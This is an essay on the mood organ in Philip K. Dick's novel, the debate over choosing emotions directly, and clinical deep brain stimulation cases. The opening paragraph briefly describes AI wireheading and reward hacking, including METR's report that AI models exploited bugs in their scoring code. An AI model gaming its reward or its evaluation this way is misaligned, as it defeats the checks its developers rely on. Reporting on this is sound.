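An AI system wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal. A cleaning robot might earn points whenever its camera shows a clean floor, and learn to point the camera at a photograph of one. Roman Yampolskiy discussed the problem in *Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2014). Researchers now often treat it as an extreme case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR described AI models that exploited bugs in the code that scored them. The mood organ resembles wireheading in that it can produce a feeling such as job satisfaction whether or not the job is going well. Otherwise the comparison is poor, and Niven's droud is a much closer match. The Deckards have no score to maximize, they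 dial for many different purposes, and Iran schedules a state that an agent seeking the greatest reward would presumably avoid.

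## How the mood organ is used in arguments about choosing emotions

Writers who mention the mood organ mostly discuss drugs or brain implants, and few bring up wireheading. People who argue about wireheading usually take their examples from Niven's fiction or Olds's experiments on rats, not from Dick. Both groups are asking whether people should choose their feelings directly, and Iran Deckard's decision to schedule despair is a difficult case for both.

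### Who cites the device

Some writers use the mood organ mainly to judge how far real technology has come. In a feature on brain stimulation, Wired (2009) suggested that Dick may have anticipated neuroengineering better than anyone, but added that "we're a long way from building a Penfield mood organ." The device also inspired the doctoral thesis of Dan Novy, a visual effects supervisor who became a researcher at MIT. Stone reports in *Hallucinations-on-demand, artificial reefs* that the thesis is about "programmable synthetic hallucinations," which Novy wants to produce by stimulating the visual cortex with magnetic fields. His machine would make people see things, so it resembles Penfield's operations more than the Deckards' mood organs.

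LaGrandeur (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Emerging Technology for Brain Enhancement*, counts the mood organ as an early fictional brain-computer interface, a direct link between a brain and a machine. He compares Dick's devices with the implants that Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing, and warns that people build such things because they can and then fail to regulate them. He draws his moral from the empathy box, which he thinks cuts people off from each other, and says little about the mood organ except that a user dials a number and gets a feeling. *Dial H for Happiness*, a Philosophy for Life blog post about the future of mood management, gives three of the mood organ's numbers and gets two wrong. It lists "long deserved peace" as 341 instead of 670, and the sense of future possibilities as 38 instead of 481.

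Few writers explicitly link the mood organ to wireheading. Bailey (2017), in *Are Brain Implants to Control Moods Ethical?*, asks whether people may use "mood organs" if these ever appear, and a few paragraphs later compares the fear of extreme happiness to wireheading. He credits Niven and does not name Dick. The consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez-Emilsson reprinted the opening scene of Dick's novel without comment on his blog, Qualia Computing, in 2017. A year earlier he had published a defense of wireheading, in which his main examples were drugs and electrodes.

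David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, complains in HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* that every discussion of lifelong happiness is spoiled by two stereotypes, soma, the pleasure drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and the rat pressing its lever. He doesn't mention the mood organ in the essay, but the Deckards fit neither stereotype, because they change their moods by machine and still go to work and quarrel about money.

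### Feelings that fit the facts

Matt Lamkin makes the fullest argument from the mood organ, in the 2012 post for Stanford Law School. He thinks people are already building the device "one drug at a time." Ritalin supplies the businesslike attitude, and antidepressants may give some people something like setting 481. He worries that such feelings can lose their connection with a person's circumstances. He would be troubled if an antidepressant left a parent with no grief at the death of a child, because he thinks emotions connect people with the world. Unpleasant emotions also give people a reason to change things. Nearly one in four American women in their forties and fifties took antidepressants when he wrote, and he wondered whether some of them had good reason to be unhappy. If so, the pills might lead them to accept a situation they would do better to change.

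Readers apply a similar standard to novels when they call a scene sentimental, meaning that the writer has evoked an emotion without earning it. Every mood on the Deckards' consoles is sentimental by that standard, since the user does nothing to earn it except turn a dial. But the standard is too strict for ordinary life, because people cheer up when the sun comes out and nobody thinks they should have earned it.

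In the comments under Lamkin's post, Stanford law professor Hank Greely noted that coffee, alcohol and rereading *Pride and Prejudice* also change a person's mood, and he asked for a good argument for drawing the line in one place instead of another. Lamkin answered that people draw such lines all the time. Coffee, alcohol and a book can all affect a driver, but only alcohol reliably makes the driving worse. He also cited Tess, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, who became happier on Prozac and felt less responsible for the people she had been helping. Greely took her case as a reason to warn patients beforehand and to prefer reversible treatments. Lamkin still worried about Tess but did not want the government to stop her.

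The mood organ does fairly well by Greely's standard, because Iran can undo setting 594 as soon as Rick leaves. But being able to reverse a mood helps little if the mood takes away the will to dial another.

Pearce replies that people can stay responsive to events without suffering. He accepts that fear, sadness and anger carried useful information for early humans, but he proposes to replace them with "gradients" of well-being. A person would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even the worst feeling would be pleasant. He wants to do this through genetic engineering and regards electrodes as a stopgap. In *Wireheading*, an essay for one of Greely's classes, Taylor (2012) argues similarly that someone with a higher baseline of happiness would still enjoy a good meal and feel worse after stubbing a toe.

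In a later revision of *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) rejects the comparison with an AI system that hacks its reward. He argues that an AI's reward stands in for a goal its designers chose, whereas nobody designed human happiness to stand in for something else. That may be right, but Lamkin thinks the parent's calm is wrong because of what has happened to the child, and this objection doesn't depend on a designer.

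Gradients deal better with the worry about losing information than with the worry that feelings won't fit events. On Pearce's scale, a bereaved parent would be less happy than before and would know that something terrible had happened. Taylor favors wireheading but writes that a person who has just had a serious loss may think it inappropriate to feel merely less happy. She would let people turn their implants off for a while, for a bereavement or even for a sad film.

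### Iran's despair

Iran shares Lamkin's view that feelings should fit the facts, since she found it unhealthy to hear the empty building and feel nothing. The mood organ had caused this lack of feeling, but she also used it to restore a fitting emotion, despair. Her case therefore counts against the idea that controlling emotions directly must destroy fitting ones.

An opponent of the device could reply that Iran's despair fits her situation only because she scheduled it, and that it would arrive on time even if the building filled up. It would also have been simpler for her to switch off 382 and let the sadness come by itself, as Taylor's user does after switching off the implant. Her inertia in the first scene, when she hasn't dialed a mood, suggests that the sadness would have come soon. Perhaps she wanted the organ to limit her despair more than to produce it.

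Pearce could ask what purpose the despair serves. Iran had already understood her situation on setting 382, so the depression gives her no new information. It doesn't seem to make her act either, since she stays on Earth despite feeling hopeless about staying. Her case gives little support to the view that painful emotions are valuable because they lead to action. It better supports the view that a fitting emotion is worth having even when it is useless.

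### Turning off guilt

R. Scott Bakker's story "Crash Space" (2015) raises a different worry, about conduct. Guilt restrains people partly because they can't switch it off. Someone who could control his guilt could turn it down before doing something shameful, and would then feel less reason not to turn it down further. The same could happen with concern for the future. A reckless person might turn it down for one evening and then see no reason to turn it up again. Bakker uses "crash space" for a situation in which people's usual ways of solving a problem seem to apply but no longer work. Human emotions developed when people could not adjust them at will, and may not govern behavior well once people gain that ability.

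Mandik's *Sliders* is a fictional letter from the future about an implant that displays a scale from 1 to 100 for each mood. The user moves a tab along the scale by an act of will. A sad person at 40 is tempted to go straight to 100 but settles for 60, which puts a bounce in his step without an embarrassing display of ecstasy. The early users take pride in such restraint. When a husband comes home late and angry, both spouses turn their anger down, whereas in Dick's novel Iran threatens to match Rick's anger at the maximum setting.

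Other users are less careful. A test subject with his willpower set near 100 decides on a whim to walk across North America, wears away his feet and bleeds to death. After the sliders go on sale, thrill-seekers turn sadism up and remorse down and commit murders. Some kill themselves afterward because they did not lower their remorse fast enough. The designers program the implants to lock out a user for an hour when a mood climbs too high, but hackers get around the lock. Mandik cites Niven and the rats, and his narrator says the designers feared wireheading from the start. The story can't show how likely any of this is. Mandik's more general point is that difficulty protects people. Meditation also changes a person's mind, but it takes years of effort, often among teachers and friends who would notice something going wrong.

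Rick has the means to do what Bakker fears, and he dials for a fresh attitude on the morning he sets out to kill more androids. But he doesn't use his console to get rid of his depression over the opera singer, so the feeling can affect what he does.

The evidence from real people is mixed. Taylor describes patients at Tulane University whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted with electrodes in the early 1950s. One depressed man stimulated himself 1,500 times an hour until the researchers took the device away. Heath said that people did not stimulate themselves constantly as long as they felt good, and both Taylor and Pearce rely on that finding. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a more worrying case, which doctors published in 1986. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic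 pain and a control to adjust the current. She found that it gave her erotic pleasure near full power. For two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, sometimes stimulating herself all day, and developed an open sore on the finger that worked the control.

Taylor points out that the woman had a history of addiction and that the doctors had not set out to give her pleasure. But people in pain or deep depression are the most likely to get an implant, so it isn't very reassuring that contented people can leave the button alone. As a safeguard, Taylor suggests that users choose their own maximum, and that anyone who wants a higher one first spend some time without the device, so that they are at least not under its influence when they ask.

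### "Wireheading Done Right"

Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, agrees that it is foolish to press one pleasure button and hope for the best. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something wonderful. Slow euphoria comes from opioids or hugging a loved one, and spiritual euphoria comes from meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs.

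He describes three ways to get wireheading wrong. The first is to ignore the brain's feedback, which weakens a drug's effect with use and leaves the opposite mood behind. The second is to get around the feedback but pursue only one euphoria. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time, so people on methamphetamine may repeat the same pleasant task for tens of hours. The third is to become a "pure replicator," someone who puts everything into surviving and competing and no longer cares whether any experience feels good or bad.

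He proposes to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily dulls itself and makes another kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, go through the cycle once a day. They are highly motivated in the morning, creative and mystical in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night, which prepares them for the next morning. They are always happy, but they never want to stay in one kind of happiness for long.

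This would avoid the problem of the self-perpetuating mood, because Leona and Link don't have to decide to leave a state. Iran's automatic reset to 481 does something similar, though only once per depression. Gómez-Emilsson has some evidence that 481, which brings new hope, is a good way out of depression. He analyzed mood reports from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 emotions. Users often moved from depressive emotions to positive ones through "hopeful" and "relieved". But the data show only which moods tend to follow one another, and hope produced by a machine might not lead to positive emotions.

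Nobody knows how to rewire a brain in this way, and Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars. His plan also excludes despair, since he wants people to feel good at all times. Leona and Link would presumably still be motivated in the morning and relaxed at night if the apartments around them emptied, and Iran would call that an absence of appropriate affect.

### A patient who asked to be happier

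Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats patients with an ongoing, adjustable current from electrodes implanted in the brain. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 article by the German neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, describes a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and they had worked fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. Nautilus reports the results.

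| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety | Patient's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 | Little change |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Slightly better |
| 3 | Near normal | Near normal | Agreed to this setting |
| 4 | 10 | None | A huge smile; "like being high on drugs" |
| 5 | Ecstasy, almost out of control | 7 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" |

The next day, before going home, the patient asked for a higher voltage. He felt fine but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall, so that good events could feel good. The ratings partly support this, since at 4 volts the man was already at 10 and good news could not have raised his score. But he had asked to be a little happier for a few weeks, and Synofzik's warning about permanent rapture doesn't really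 address that request.

Synofzik and his colleagues also argued that doctors don't have to exceed an established therapeutic level when a patient wants them to, just as patients don't set their own pacemakers. Frank objects that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. Bailey similarly thinks legal authorities should not interfere when people voluntarily alter their own minds.

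The doctors did not think it necessarily unethical to raise someone's happiness with electrodes. They said that nobody had shown it to be good for people, and that it was expensive, at about $20,000 for the equipment and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. The expense is a good reason not to implant electrodes in healthy people, but it is a weaker reason here, because the man already had electrodes and a higher voltage would mainly have run down a $5,000 battery sooner.

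Frank is surely right that the patient knew how he felt, and Synofzik relied on the patient's ratings to choose the voltage. But the man had experienced 4 volts only during a test, so he knew little about what living that way for weeks would be like. In his favor, he made the request at 3 volts, when his mood was close to normal. He had also disliked 5 volts, so he was not simply seeking the maximum, as Mandik's thrill-seekers are.

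A young woman in the Netherlands made a less convincing request to her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys. Stimulation had not reduced her compulsions, but it made her very happy, and she asked him to leave the settings alone. Denys turned the device off and told her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy. She asked while the device was on, so the stimulation may have affected her judgment of it, much as setting 594 would affect Iran's judgment of Rick.

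Synofzik could have let his patient try a slightly higher voltage for a few weeks, then return to 3 volts to discuss it. Instead the patient gave in, went home, and soon stopped coming to his checkups. Frank suggests that the patient may have found a doctor more willing to raise the voltage.

### What mood stimulation can do

Doctors who treat depression with deep brain stimulation mostly don't try to produce happiness. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered the treatment, says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and leaves the rest to them. In her first operation, in 2003, 9 volts at the lowest contact on the electrode did nothing. At the next contact, half a millimeter higher, 6 volts gave the patient a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published results for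 six patients in 2005, and in 2008 Lozano's team reported that 12 of 20 patients had responded after six months. The lasting improvement came gradually and without euphoria. One patient, who had once had a drinking problem, sat at home waiting for a high until Mayberg explained that the treatment wouldn't produce one.

Electrodes can produce elation too, often as a side effect. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience*, seven of 18 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder described spells of hypomania, a mild form of mania, after a change in stimulator settings. The spells lasted about two days, and most of the patients wished they had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much. For Parkinson's disease, surgeons stimulate a different region to improve movement, and hypomania can start within a minute, with euphoria and expansive laughter, according to *Theta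 Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) recorded one such patient on video in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*.

*The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a case similar to Iran's despair. A 54-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and no history of psychiatric problems became acutely depressed after stimulation. His depression was reversible, as Iran intends hers to be, but unlike her, he did not choose it.

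Doctors using deep brain stimulation (DBS) have no manual of numbered moods. They have to find the useful electrode contacts by trial and error in each patient, and about two-thirds of contacts have no notable effect on mood, according to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*. Another approach is to record the brain activity that goes with a good mood and then reproduce it. Bailey describes a team at the University of Southern California that learned to read moods from the brain activity of six people with epilepsy and hoped to recreate the good ones by stimulation. The neuroscientist Christine Denny had already replayed the brain activity pattern associated with a safe place in mice while they were somewhere frightening, and they behaved as if they felt safe.

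Pearce lists clinical trials of closed-loop stimulation for mood disorders among the developments of 2024 to 2026. A closed-loop device monitors the brain and adjusts its own current, so even a patient too depressed to reach for a dial could use it.
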